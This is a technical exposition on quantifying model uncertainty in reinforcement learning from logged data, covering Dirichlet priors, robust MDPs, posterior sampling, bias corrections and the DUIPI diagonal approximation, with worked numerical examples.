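Setting $\alpha=0$ reproduces the relative frequencies, with slightly smaller error bars when more than one successor has occurred, because the divisor is $n+1$ instead of $n-1$. This choice suits a system known to be deterministic, where one observation of a state-action pair is enough to determine its successor. Schneegass and colleagues used it for a version of their archery benchmark in which the archer's moves always succeed.

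Setting $\alpha=1$ makes every possible list of transition probabilities equally likely before any data are seen. This has the same effect as adding 100 imaginary observations, one for each state, to the two real ones. About 97 per cent of the probability then goes to states that have never followed this action, and the observed successor would have to occur 98 times in a row before its estimated probability reached one half. The error bar on this estimate is tiny because nearly every way of dividing a total of one among 100 states gives each state a small share. The flat prior is therefore a strong assumption that the successors are widely scattered, although it may look cautious. If the transition is certain, the estimate of 0.03 for the observed successor is 58 standard deviations too low.

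This also affects the values. If the observed successor is worth 10 and every other state is worth 0, the expected value of the next state is 10 ± 0 with relative frequencies and 0.3 ± 0.17 with $\alpha=1$. Under the flat prior, all rarely tried actions look alike, because each seems to lead to an average of all the states.

Hans and Udluft consider both settings unreasonable for most applications. They use $\alpha = m/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $m$ is the average number of successors per state-action pair. The imaginary observations then add up to $m$, regardless of the number of states. In the example with $m=2$, the next state is worth 5.1 ± 2.2. A few real observations soon outweigh this prior, but two identical ones don't reduce the error bar to zero. If the transition is really certain, the true value is only 2.2 standard deviations from the estimate. The user has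 to supply $m$ or estimate it from the log. Hans mentions a hierarchical prior by Friedman and Singer (1999) that has a similar aim and first assigns probabilities to the possible sets of successors.

Schneegass and colleagues consider it crucial that the prior represents the user's belief. The probability attached to a performance limit therefore depends on that belief, so two engineers with different priors will get different limits from the same logged data. On the gas turbine, at least, $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$ led to comparable best results.

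### Independence between state-action pairs

Both estimators set the covariances between state-action pairs to zero. This is reasonable for sampling error, since the error at one pair has little to do with the error at another. It fails when something has affected the whole log, such as a miscalibrated sensor or a cold month, like the broken tape measure in the previous section. If errors at ten state-action pairs each contribute a standard deviation of 1 to some value, assuming independence gives a total standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, but the correct total is 10 if a common cause makes all the errors push the value in the same direction.

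Assuming independence also wastes data. A turbine at 70 per cent load probably behaves much as it does at 71 per cent, but under this assumption a thousand observations of one state do not improve the estimate for the other. The full covariance matrix can include covariances between neighbouring state-action pairs, which Schneegass and colleagues call "reasonable and interesting" in the 2010 chapter, but they do not use them in their experiments.

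Including such covariances would change only the error bars, so data from a well-explored state still would not improve the estimate for a poorly explored neighbour. A hierarchical Bayesian model can change both the estimates and the error bars by treating the transition probabilities of similar states as draws from one common distribution. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) calls such models more practical than independent Dirichlet priors because they can generalise among states even when the log has far fewer observations than there are states.

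### Errors that more data cannot remove

All of this assumes that a single fixed MDP generated the logged data. If that is false, collecting more data shrinks the error bar without removing the error the assumption causes.

The states may not satisfy the Markov condition. Plant measurements are continuous, so a finite table requires dividing them into cells. For the gas turbine, Schneegass and colleagues divided each dimension of a four-dimensional state, which they call "approximate Markovian", into four, five or six intervals, giving 256, 625 or 1,296 states. Conditions still vary within a cell, and the policy affects which of them occur.

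Suppose the machine's running state covers both cool and hot running, and the hard setting trips the machine with probability 0 when it is cool and 0.4 when it is hot. Under the old controller, the machine spent half its time in each condition. After 10,000 recorded hours, the estimated trip probability is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the forecast value of always running hard is 1.7 ± 0.3. But if always running hard keeps the machine hot, the policy's true value is −11.8.

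Smaller cells reduce this kind of error, but each one contains fewer observations. The 10,000 turbine observations average about 39 per state on the coarsest grid and 8 on the finest, before they are divided among actions. Schneegass and colleagues note that the uncertainty grows as the grid gets finer. The error bars measure only this shortage of data, so it would be a mistake to choose the grid with the smallest error bars for that reason alone.

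The dynamics may also change over time, and Hans names wear as one cause. If the trip probability rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 over 1,000 recorded hours, the estimate from the full log is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.013. The current value of 0.3 is almost eight standard deviations higher. Using only the last 100 hours would give about 0.29 ± 0.045, which is less precise but much closer to the current value.

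The error bars also assume that the dynamics stay constant in the future. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that if the transition probabilities are redrawn at random at every step, independently for each state, the expected return depends only on their averages. If we know the distribution of $p$, the expected return for the repeating state in the previous section would then be 2.86, with no model uncertainty. The error bar of 1.54 exists because the same unknown $p$ applies at every step.

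Finally, the engineer's list of states has to be correct. A Dirichlet prior spreads probability only over listed states. If the machine can burn out but never has, and burning out is not on the list, every estimator here gives it a probability of zero with an error bar of zero. Listing impossible states does harm mainly under the flat prior. Adding 100 of them to the earlier example halves the estimate for $\alpha=1$, from 0.03 to 0.015, but barely changes it for $\alpha=m/|S|$.

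### Planning for the worst model

An engineer who distrusts priors can give up the distribution and keep only a set of plausible models. A robust MDP, an idea that goes back to the 1970s, consists of an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of transition probabilities and the objective

$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal P} R(\pi,P),$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if the true probabilities are $P$. The members of the set carry no weights. It makes no difference whether the worst one is likely or barely plausible.

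After five hours without a trip, a 95 per cent confidence bound allows trip probabilities up to 0.45. For the worst of these, always running hard is worth −14.6, so the robust policy is the gentle setting. Grand-Clément shows that if such a set contains the true model with probability 95 per cent, the robust policy achieves at least its worst-case return with that probability or higher, because a true model inside the set can be no worse than the set's worst member.

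For arbitrary uncertainty sets, Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time. The best policy may also have to learn from past outcomes. In one of his examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other always to a bad one, but the controller does not know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy that ignores the past guarantees a return of 2.4, while a policy that guesses once and then sticks to the good action guarantees 4.3.

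Most work therefore assumes that the set is rectangular. In the simplest version, each state-action pair has its own set $\mathcal P_{sa}$, and an imaginary adversary chooses from each one separately. The worst case then fits into the Bellman backup:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P\in\mathcal P_{sa}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that robust values of this kind are the unique fixed point of such a backup, and that each backup multiplies the distance to it by at most $\gamma$.

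Rectangularity corresponds to independence between state-action pairs, but the two assumptions affect the result very differently. In the earlier example, ten independent errors each contribute a standard deviation of 1 to a value. Error propagation puts the two-sigma limit at 2 × √10 = 6.3 below the forecast. If each error can instead vary by two standard deviations either way, the rectangular worst case is 20 below the forecast, because the adversary makes all ten errors as harmful as possible at once. For normal errors, the chance that all ten are that bad is less than one in $10^{16}$. The true value almost certainly exceeds this worst case, but the set contains the true model with a probability of only 63 per cent, so the general theorem guarantees the bound only with that probability.

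Hans and Udluft raised this objection in 2009, writing that planning for the worst case "often results in too conservative policies". Later work on robust MDPs largely agrees about the usual sets, but attributes the problem to how they are constructed. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) argues that a set gives a valid lower bound if its worst member produces a backed-up value below the true one, even if the set does not contain the true probabilities. This only has to hold for the value function actually computed, whereas a confidence region protects against errors for every possible policy. For example, with 100 possible successors and roughly normal errors, an elliptical 95 per cent confidence region extends 11 standard deviations in every direction, while a one-sided 95 per cent bound for a single value function needs 1.6.

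Better uncertainty sets only partly solve the problem. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* treats robust MDPs as a tractable approximation to percentile optimisation, which maximises the return that a policy exceeds with a stated probability. According to *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the result depends mainly on the size of the sets, and sets built from Bayesian credible regions can be sub-optimal for this goal even with an optimised shape.

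Another approach links the states. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the transition probabilities of all state-action pairs are mixtures of a few common factors, and only the factors are uncertain. With the same budget of uncertainty, this set gave less pessimistic worst-case estimates than one in which every state varies separately, while the two robust policies performed about equally well on the estimated model. The links may not explain the gain, however. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that one can solve such problems without the links, by letting each state-action pair vary separately within the range the factors allow. The worst case is the same, so the improvement must come from that range being narrower than in the comparison set.

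The pessimism of a rectangular set does protect against changing dynamics. Grand-Clément's results show that if the set is also convex and closed, the best guaranteed return is the same whether the adversary fixes the transition probabilities once or can change them at every step. The guarantee therefore still holds for a machine whose trip probability changes with wear, as long as the new probability is in the set. The error bars from uncertainty propagation are valid only if that probability stays fixed.

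## How accurate is the computed uncertainty?

Error propagation approximates the curve that relates transition probabilities to values by its tangent at the estimated model. An engineer with a posterior distribution over models can check the result without this approximation by drawing many complete models from the posterior and computing the policy's value in each. The spread of those values is the model uncertainty.

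### Sampling whole models

Hans sets out the procedure in his thesis:

1. Compute the best policy $\pi$ for the posterior mean model.
2. Draw a list of transition probabilities for every state-action pair from its Dirichlet posterior. This takes one draw from a gamma distribution per successor, with shape parameter $\alpha^d(s')$, after which each draw is divided by their sum.
3. Evaluate $\pi$ on the drawn model, which gives one Q-value per state-action pair.
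4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $K$ times, and take the mean and standard deviation of the $K$ values for each pair.

Hans rejects the seemingly simpler approach of skipping step 1 and solving each drawn model for its own best policy. Hans considers this inconsistent because it mixes the Q-functions of different policies, and no single policy has the resulting distribution of values.

In the two-state machine, after five hours at the hard setting without a trip, and with $\alpha=1$, always running hard is worth 7.3 on average over the posterior, and the gentle setting is worth 10. Solving each drawn machine separately gives an average of 12.5, because the hard setting is chosen only in the 47 per cent of drawn machines where it is better. An operator can't choose this way without knowing which machine is the real one.

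Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, had already drawn models from a Dirichlet posterior. They solved each model for its own optimal Q-values because they wanted to decide when an agent should try an uncertain action. They estimated how much the agent would gain by learning the action's true value, added this gain to the action's average value, and picked the action with the highest total. For the machine, the gain from knowing the true trip probability is the difference between 12.5 and 10. Hans had to hold the policy fixed instead, because he needed the prospects of one policy that somebody is about to install. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, followed Dearden, Friedman and Andre in keeping a full posterior over models.

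### A task with three states

Hans tests the sampling method on a small invented task. In state 1, action 1 always gives a reward of 0.1 and stays in state 1, while action 2 gives no reward and leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. In states 2 and 3, action 2 returns to state 1 with no reward. Action 1 in these states has a 50% chance of giving a reward of 2 and moving from state 2 to state 3, or from 3 to 2. Otherwise, it gives a reward of −2.1 and the state doesn't change.

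The gamble loses 0.05 on average, so the best policy is to stay in state 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, which fits the published values, staying there has a value of 1.

The log holds 13 transitions. The gamble succeeded in three of four attempts in state 3 and in one of two in state 2. Hans starts from a Dirichlet prior with $\alpha=0.5$ for each successor. The best policy for the posterior mean model leaves state 1 and then gambles for as long as possible. In the real task, this policy has a value of −0.45 from state 1.

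The table gives the plug-in values, the means and standard deviations over 1,000 sampled models for the same policy, and the corresponding results for a policy computed with $\xi=1$.

| State, action | Plug-in value | Sampled, same policy | Sampled, ξ = 1 policy | Performance limit, ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 2.53 | 1.21 ± 5.28 | 0.99 ± 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 1, leave | 2.65 | 1.23 ± 5.71 | 1.04 ± 0.72 | 0.32 |
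| 2, gamble | 2.63 | 1.05 ± 6.76 | 1.05 ± 1.26 | −0.21 |
| 2, return | 2.51 | 1.17 ± 5.41 | 0.97 ± 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 3, gamble | 3.36 | 1.72 ± 6.18 | 1.60 ± 1.34 | 0.26 |
| 3, return | 2.51 | 1.15 ± 5.42 | 1.00 ± 0.70 | 0.30 |

The advantage of leaving state 1 has a standard deviation of 5.71, which makes it worthless as evidence. Its centre has also moved, from 2.65 to 1.23, and in state 2 the sampled means reverse the ranking of the two actions.

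More samples would not close this gap. The standard error of a mean over 1,000 models is $5.71/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.18, so chance does not explain a difference of 1.42. Hans gives the reason as

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)] \neq f(\mathbb{E}[X])$$

for a nonlinear function $f$. Here $X$ stands for the transition probabilities and $f$ for the whole series of backups. The plug-in value is the value of the average model, whereas the engineer wants the average of the values. In the repeating-state example, where $Q=p/(1-0.9p)$, suppose $p$ is either 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. The two values are 1.9 and 4.7, with an average of 3.3, but the value at the average $p$ of 0.8 is only 2.9.

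But not all of the 1.42 seems to come from nonlinearity. Recomputing the plug-in value from the 13 listed transitions, with a discount factor of 0.9 and the observed rewards, gives 2.18 instead of 2.65. The published figures for staying in state 1 and for returning to it agree with this set-up, but those for the gambles do not, so the thesis's plug-in calculation probably treated the gambles' rewards differently. The recomputed value reduces the gap to about 1.

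On this task, the closed-form error propagation formula gives a standard deviation of 5.0 for leaving state 1, which is 12 per cent smaller than the 5.71 from sampling. This error is modest next to the other uncertainties in a log of 13 transitions.

With $\xi=1$, the computed policy stays in state 1 and returns there from states 2 and 3. This is the best policy for the real task. In state 1 it gives up 0.05 of expected value for a smaller error bar. The decision in state 3 is close, with limits of 0.30 and 0.26, so a different set of 1,000 models could reverse it. The standard deviation falls from 5.71 to 0.56 because the new policy rarely depends on the poorly known gambles.

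### Which way the bias goes

For the repeating state with its Beta(8, 2) posterior, the exact mean value is 3.48 and the exact standard deviation is 1.79. Error propagation gave a plug-in value of 2.86 and a standard deviation of 1.54, both too low. In the three-state task, the plug-in value was too high.

Mannor and colleagues derived a correction by keeping the second-order terms of the expansion. Mannor and colleagues, in the electronic companion to their 2007 paper, give a version for Dirichlet posteriors. For a deterministic policy, and with data that are independent between state-action pairs, it amounts to

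$$\mathbb{E}[Q(x)] \approx \hat Q(x) + \gamma\sum_y N(x,y)\,c(y),$$

$$c(y)=\sum_{s',s''}\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(P(s'|y),P(s''|y)\bigr)\;N(s',y)\,\bigl[R(y,s'')+\gamma V(s'')\bigr].$$

As before, $N(s',y)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to pair $y$ after starting from state $s'$. The term $c(y)$ is the covariance between the value of using $y$ and how often the system will return to $y$, both of which depend on the same unknown probabilities.

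If $p$ is high in the repeating state, each attempt is worth more and there are more attempts to come, so the covariance is positive and the mean lies above the plug-in value. In the gamble, a loss leaves the system where it is, so if losses are more likely than estimated, the system also returns to the same losing gamble more often. This makes the covariance negative and puts the mean below the plug-in value.

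The correction is accurate in both examples. It raises the value of the repeating state from 2.86 to 3.45, close to the exact mean of 3.48. In the three-state task, it lowers the recomputed value from 2.18 to 1.15, and the sampled mean was 1.23 with a standard error of 0.18.

Mannor and colleagues also give a frequentist version of the formula, which they rightly call almost identical to the Bayesian one, but an engineer has to apply the two corrections in opposite directions. The frequentist version holds the true value fixed and predicts how far plug-in values will exceed it on average over many logs. For the machine that always runs hard, the true value is 1.7, and the formula predicts an average plug-in value of 3.6 over five-hour logs. The actual average is 3.5. An engineer correcting for this bias would subtract it from the forecast. In the Bayesian version, the log is fixed and the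 true value varies, and the engineer adds the correction to the plug-in value. With few observations, the choice between the two versions can matter more than the size of the correction.

The bias in the estimated value hardly matters when there are many observations. Mannor and colleagues prove that the ratio of standard deviation to bias grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of observations of the least-sampled state-action pair that the policy uses. In their mail-order data, with about 1.6 million observations per sample and a discount factor of 0.98, the bias for the firm's existing policy was 0.4 per cent of the value and the standard deviation was 3.3 per cent. At a discount factor of 0.996, the bias was 2.4 per cent and the standard deviation 5.3 per cent, so the bias becomes larger relative to the standard deviation as the horizon gets longer.

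### Does ξ = 2 mean 97.7 per cent?

Schneegass and colleagues call $Q-\xi\sigma Q$ the guaranteed performance, and give the example of $\xi=2$, for which the probability is about 0.977 if the Q-values are normally distributed. Hans reads it the same way. Neither shows that Q-values computed from few observations are normally distributed.

We can compute the true probability in the repeating-state example because $Q$ rises with $p$ and the distribution of $p$ is known. The table compares it with the normal reading for the original task and for a variant in which each repeat gives a reward of −1 instead of +1. The variant has a plug-in value of −2.86 and the same error bar of 1.54.

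| Probability that the true value exceeds the limit | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | ξ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Each repeat pays 1 | 92.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Each repeat costs 1 | 72.9% | 89.0% | 96.7% |

The distribution of values has a long tail, because a $p$ close to 1 keeps the process going for a long time. When repeats are rewarded, the tail consists of high values and the two-sigma lower limit is too cautious. At $\xi=2$ it is −0.22, although this task can't have a negative value. When repeats are penalised, the tail consists of low values, and the true value falls below the limit with a probability of 11 per cent, nearly five times the nominal 2.3 per cent. This second case is more worrying for a plant, where the expensive outcome is often a fault that persists.

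Part of the shortfall comes from the tangent approximation. Replacing the propagated mean and standard deviation with the exact ones raises the figure from 89.0 to 95.2 per cent. Sampling also lets an engineer drop the normal assumption and set the limit at the value that 97.7 per cent of the samples exceed. For the costly variant this limit is −7.8, compared with −5.9 from error propagation. Estimating it well requires a large sample, since only 23 of 1,000 sampled values fall below it.

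A Chebyshev bound also avoids the normal assumption. Mannor and colleagues mention it in their 2004 paper as a way to obtain confidence bounds, and it holds for any distribution whose mean and standard deviation are known. However, it is loose. The one-sided version guarantees only 80 per cent confidence at $\xi=2$, and reaching 97.7 per cent requires $\xi=6.5$.

The best evidence for normality comes from the mail-order data. Mannor and colleagues divided the records into 250 samples of about 657,000 observations each and used every sample to compute the value of the firm's existing policy, averaged over the 64 states. A standard test did not reject normality in any instance. With a discount factor of 0.98, the value from the full data set lay within one estimated standard deviation 68.8 per cent of the time and within two 95.5 per cent of the time, close to the 68 and 95 per cent expected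 under normality. With a discount factor of 0.996, the figures dropped to 63.0 and 92.2 per cent. But these samples hold some 10,000 observations per state. The central limit theorem, which Mannor and colleagues cite, predicts normality for samples that large but gives little reason to expect it with a log of 13 transitions.

The probability also depends on the prior. The flat prior over 100 successors in the previous section gave an estimate 58 standard deviations too low, and no reasonable $\xi$ can correct an error that large.

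Even with normal errors and a sound prior, the guarantee applies to each state-action pair separately. Schneegass and colleagues define it to mean that the true value at each pair should exceed that pair's limit with the stated probability. For 100 states, the chance that all the limits hold at $\xi=2$ would be $0.977^{100}$, or about 10 per cent, if the errors were independent, and 97.7 per cent if they all came from one shared source. Real tasks lie somewhere between, since neighbouring states share most of their future. An engineer who wanted to be 97.7 per cent sure that all 100 limits hold, however the errors are related, would need $\xi=3.5$. If the plant always starts in the same state, only the limit for that state matters.

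### Policies chosen from the same log

So far we have treated the policy as given, but in practice the engineer computes it from the same log she uses for the error bars. Maximising then biases the forecast upward. Mannor and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and two actions, both with a true mean reward of zero.

Suppose an engineer tries each of several such actions once, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 1. For an action chosen in advance, the observed reward minus two standard deviations lies below the true mean with a probability of 97.7 per cent. The probability is 95.5 per cent for the action with the highest observed reward out of two, 79 per cent out of ten, and 10 per cent out of a hundred. A frequentist confidence statement applies to many logs with the policy held fixed, but here the policy depends on the log.

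Bayesian inference conditions on the observed log, so the posterior for a policy's value is the same whether the engineer picked the policy by optimising, by tossing a coin or before seeing the data. If the prior is right, the posterior needs no correction for selection.

The result depends on that proviso. With a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation 1, the engineer halves every observed reward, which also halves the part of the winner's reward that was due to luck. The two-sigma limit for the best-looking action is then correct 97.7 per cent of the time on average over tasks drawn from the prior, however many actions there are. If all 100 actions have a mean of exactly zero, it is correct 79 per cent of the time. With a completely flat prior, the rewards are not shrunk at all, and the figure is 10 per cent again.

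The argument also requires the true posterior, which error propagation only approximates. An optimiser that ranks policies by plug-in value tends to select policies whose plug-in value exceeds their posterior mean, such as the gambling policy in the three-state task.

Mannor and colleagues computed an optimal mailing policy from 1 per cent of the records in the mail-order data, about 1.6 million observations, and evaluated it on the rest. The selection effect made the forecast too high by about 2.1 dollars per customer, or 6.3 per cent of the true optimum of 33.59 dollars. For the firm's existing policy, the standard deviation at this sample size was about 0.95 dollars. The advice to ignore the bias because the standard deviation is larger therefore holds for a policy fixed in advance but not for an optimised one. If the optimised policy had a similar standard deviation, a margin of two standard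 deviations would not have covered the average overstatement.

Their remedy is to split the records, compute the policy from one part and estimate its value from the other. Errors in the second part did not influence the choice of policy, so the frequentist formulas for bias and variance apply again. Splitting fails if both parts share an error, for instance because the analyst assumed the wrong functional form for the model. It also can't improve the policy. The mailing policy computed from 20 per cent of the records still earned about 0.9 per cent less than the best one.

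A mail-order firm with 164 million observations can set some aside for checking. With 13 transitions, or five hours at the hard setting, each observation set aside makes the computed policy worse, and those set aside are too few to give a useful error bar.

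## What is lost when correlations are ignored to save computation?

The full-matrix method stores and updates a covariance for every pair drawn from the Q-values, transition probabilities and rewards. A model with 100 states and five actions has 500 Q-values, 50,000 transition probabilities and 50,000 rewards, so the matrix has about 10 billion entries and would take up 80 gigabytes if stored in full. With 400 states it would need about 20 terabytes.

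In 2009 Hans and Udluft proposed keeping only this matrix's diagonal, which holds the variances. They called the algorithm DUIPI, for "diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration".

### The variance update

DUIPI runs one extra update alongside each Bellman backup:

$$\begin{aligned}\sigma^2 Q'(s,a) = {}& \sum_{s'} \bigl[\gamma \hat P(s'|s,a)\bigr]^2\,\sigma^2 V(s') \\ &+ \sum_{s'} \bigl[\hat R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]^2\,\sigma^2\hat P(s'|s,a) \\ &+ \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)^2\,\sigma^2\hat R(s,a,s').\end{aligned}$$

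The top line carries over the error in the values of the next states, the middle line adds the error in the transition probabilities, and the bottom line adds the error in the rewards. The square brackets contain the same derivatives that the full-matrix method uses. DUIPI multiplies the square of each derivative by the variance of its input and sums the results, as if the errors in the inputs were independent.

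If the policy picks one definite action in each state, $\sigma^2V(s)$ is the variance of that action's Q-value. If it picks actions at random, the variance is

$$\sigma^2 V(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)^2\,\sigma^2 Q(s,a).$$

### What it costs

Hans and Udluft timed both methods on Wet-Chicken, a benchmark in which a canoeist moves on a rectangular grid of river positions. The table shows how long each method took to compute one policy on a single core of a desktop processor. The second and third columns show how, according to Hans, time and memory grow with the number of states $\lvert S\rvert$ and actions $\lvert A\rvert$.

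| Method | Time per round of backups | Memory | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid | 20×20 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert$ | $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert$ | – | – | – |
| DUIPI | $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert$ | $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert$ | 0.002 s | 0.034 s | 1.61 s |
| Full matrix | $(\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert)^{2.376}$ | $\lvert S\rvert^5\lvert A\rvert^3$ | 5.61 s | 1,100 s | could not run |

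On the 10×10 grid, DUIPI was about 32,000 times faster. It needs the same order of time and memory as value iteration because it adds only a few sums over the same successor states.

The published growth rates for the full matrix are not very reliable. The exponent 2.376 comes from the fastest matrix multiplication known in 1990, applied to a matrix with one row per state-action pair. At that rate, going from 25 to 100 states should multiply the time by 27, but the measured time rose by a factor of 196, which is closer to $\lvert S\rvert^{3.8}$. This is probably because each backup also has to update the covariances between Q-values and transition probabilities, a block that can have $\lvert S\rvert$ times as many columns as the block for the Q-values alone. If the time kept growing at the measured rate, one policy for the 20×20 grid would take two and a half days. The published memory figure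 is too high, since counting the entries of the matrix gives only $\lvert S\rvert^4\lvert A\rvert^2$.

If each action leads to only a few states, most of those entries are zero and a program can skip them. Schneegass and colleagues say this let them run uncertainty propagation on a gas turbine model with 1,296 states. They still advise that the full matrix may be impractical beyond a few hundred states.

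### Errors that come back

In the one-state example, where the full calculation gave an error bar of 1.54, each backup at the final value adds a fresh error of 0.43 to 0.72 times the old one. Both come from the same misjudged probability and should be added directly, but DUIPI adds their squares:

$$\sigma^2 = 0.72^2\,\sigma^2 + 0.43^2, \qquad \sigma = \frac{0.43}{\sqrt{1-0.72^2}} = 0.62.$$

DUIPI's error bar is 2.5 times too small, and the discrepancy grows with the discount factor. For a state that almost always returns to itself, the correct error bar is $\sqrt{(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)}$ times DUIPI's, or 4.4 times for $\gamma=0.9$ and 14 times for $\gamma=0.99$.

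The same thing happens when different next states lead to the same later state. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to ten states, all of which then lead to one state whose value is poorly known. If the estimate of that value is too high, all ten states' estimates are too high, and averaging them does not reduce the error. DUIPI treats the ten errors as independent and divides the error bar by √10, or about 3.2.

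Ignoring correlations can make the error bar too small but never too large. The closed form for a fixed policy multiplies each local variance by $N(x,y)^2$, the square of the expected discounted number of visits. $N(x,y)$ is the sum of the weights of all paths from $x$ to $y$, where a path's weight is its probability times its discount. The correct calculation squares this sum, whereas DUIPI squares each weight and then adds the squares. For positive numbers, the square of a sum is at least as large as the sum of the squares, and the two are equal only if there is a single path. In the one-state example, the weights are 1, 0.72, 0.52 and so on. The square of their sum is 12.8, while the sum of their squares is 2.1.

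DUIPI therefore handles this part correctly in a task where the system never revisits a state and separate routes never rejoin, such as a fixed sequence of different production steps with separately estimated rewards. Hans and Udluft defend the approximation more broadly, arguing that correlations are small in many tasks because different state-action pairs are rarely likely to lead to the same next state. But this argument covers only one step. If a controller keeps returning a plant to one operating point, nearly all states have the same long-run future, even if their immediate successors differ.

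### Probabilities that must sum to one

DUIPI also drops the covariances between the estimated probabilities of a single state-action pair's successors. These covariances are never negligible. With two possible successors, for example, the errors in the two probabilities have a correlation of −1 no matter how much data there is.

Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, worth 100 and 102 including the discounted value of the next state, and the Dirichlet parameters add up to 10. Each probability then has a standard deviation of √(0.25/11) = 0.151. If one probability is too high by 0.151, the other is too low by the same amount, and the expected value changes by 0.151 × 2 = 0.30. DUIPI instead calculates

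$$0.151 \times \sqrt{100^2+102^2} = 21.5.$$

This error bar is 71 times too large. It also depends on where the engineer sets the zero point of the rewards. If we subtract 101 from both outcomes, they are worth −1 and 1, and DUIPI gives 0.21, which is too small. The correct answer is 0.30 in both cases, because shifting both outcomes equally does not change the difference between them.

The Wet-Chicken grid has values of this sort. With an average reward of about 6 per step and the discount factor of 0.95 that Hans and Udluft used, a state is worth roughly 120. They found that when observations are few and $\xi$ is high, the error bars dominate DUIPI's choice of action. The inflated probability term may be part of the reason, though they don't discuss it.

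This error is cheap to correct. Write $x(s') = \hat R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')$ for the worth of each outcome. With a Dirichlet posterior, the middle line of the update should be

$$\frac{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,x(s')^2 - \bigl[\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,x(s')\bigr]^2}{\alpha^d_0+1}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the outcomes under the estimated probabilities. Computing it takes one pass over the successors, which DUIPI already makes. The correction doesn't need the covariances between different state-action pairs, which are the ones that take a lot of memory to store.

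The two errors can occur together, as they do for the invented machine after five hours at the hard setting without a trip, with $\alpha=1$. Always running hard has a plug-in value of 6.3, with a standard deviation of 10.5 from the full-matrix calculation and 1.6 from DUIPI. The lower limit, two standard deviations below the plug-in value, is −14.7 for the full matrix and 3.2 for DUIPI. Under the posterior, the true value has a 97 per cent probability of exceeding the full-matrix limit, close to the nominal 97.7, but only a 70 per cent probability of exceeding the DUIPI limit.

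Now suppose an accountant moves a fixed cost of 100 per hour to another budget, which adds 100 to the reward for every hour, including the restart. Every value rises by 1,000 and the decision stays the same. The full-matrix error bar is still 10.5, but DUIPI's original error bar goes from 1.6 to 280, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the correct one. With the corrected middle line, DUIPI's error bar is 1.9 before and after the change. It no longer depends on the added constant, but it is still far too small because the machine keeps returning to the same setting.

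### A missing square in the printed algorithm

The published descriptions are inconsistent in how they treat policies that choose actions at random. The equations in the 2009 paper, the 2010 chapter by Schneegass and colleagues, and Hans's thesis all weight the variance of each action by $\pi(s,a)^2$, but the step-by-step algorithms in the chapter and the thesis use $\pi(s,a)$ without the square.

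Error propagation without covariances requires squaring the policy's action probabilities, which is correct if the errors of the actions are independent. The equation includes this square, but the printed algorithm omits it. The two agree for a policy that picks a single action with certainty, since 0 and 1 are their own squares. For a policy that picks each of five equally uncertain actions with probability 0.2, the algorithm gives an error bar for the state that is √5, or about 2.2, times larger than the equation does. DUIPI starts from an even mixture of actions but switches entirely to the best-looking one in the first round. The algorithm's results therefore differ from the equation's only if the preferred action in some state changes in a later round, because the policy can then become a mixture again.

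The version without the square is sometimes more accurate. Suppose two actions both lead to the repeating state with no immediate reward. Each has a correct error bar of 1.38, and so does any mixture of them, because they depend on the same unknown probability. If the policy picks each action half the time, the equation gives 0.98, while the printed algorithm gives the correct 1.38. Whatever the correlations, the variance of a mixture never exceeds the average of the variances weighted by $\pi$, so the printed version is cautious at this step, while the equation assumes that the errors partly cancel.

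The choice also affects which policy the method prefers. With the squares, mixing two similar actions reduces the error bar, so penalising uncertainty encourages mixing. Dropping the squares removes this effect, because no mixture then has a smaller error bar than its least uncertain action.

### Exploring with a negative ξ

Besides giving false confidence in a policy, an error bar that is too small can make a controller that is still learning stop exploring too early. Such a controller can choose what to try next, and it has to balance exploration, which gathers information, against exploitation of what it already knows. With a negative $\xi$, the rule $Q-\xi\sigma Q$ adds a bonus to uncertain actions, and an error bar that is too small makes this bonus too small.

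*Uncertainty Propagation for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Hans and Udluft, 2010) tested this use on two small tasks from earlier research. RiverSwim has six states in a row, numbered 0 to 5, and two actions. Swimming left always succeeds, and in state 0 it earns a reward of 5. Swimming right is against the current, and from the middle states the swimmer moves forward with probability 0.3, stays in place with probability 0.6 and moves back with probability 0.1. In state 5, swimming right earns 10,000 with probability 0.3 and otherwise carries the swimmer back. The best policy is always to swim right, which would earn about 3.3 million over 5,000 steps. Always swimming left from state 0 would earn 25,000.

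The other task, Trap, is a maze with 18 states and four directions of movement. The agent collects a flag and delivers it to a goal for a reward of 1, but one state is a trap that costs 10. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and sideways otherwise. (Hans's thesis gives the cost of the trap as 2.1, but reports the same results.)

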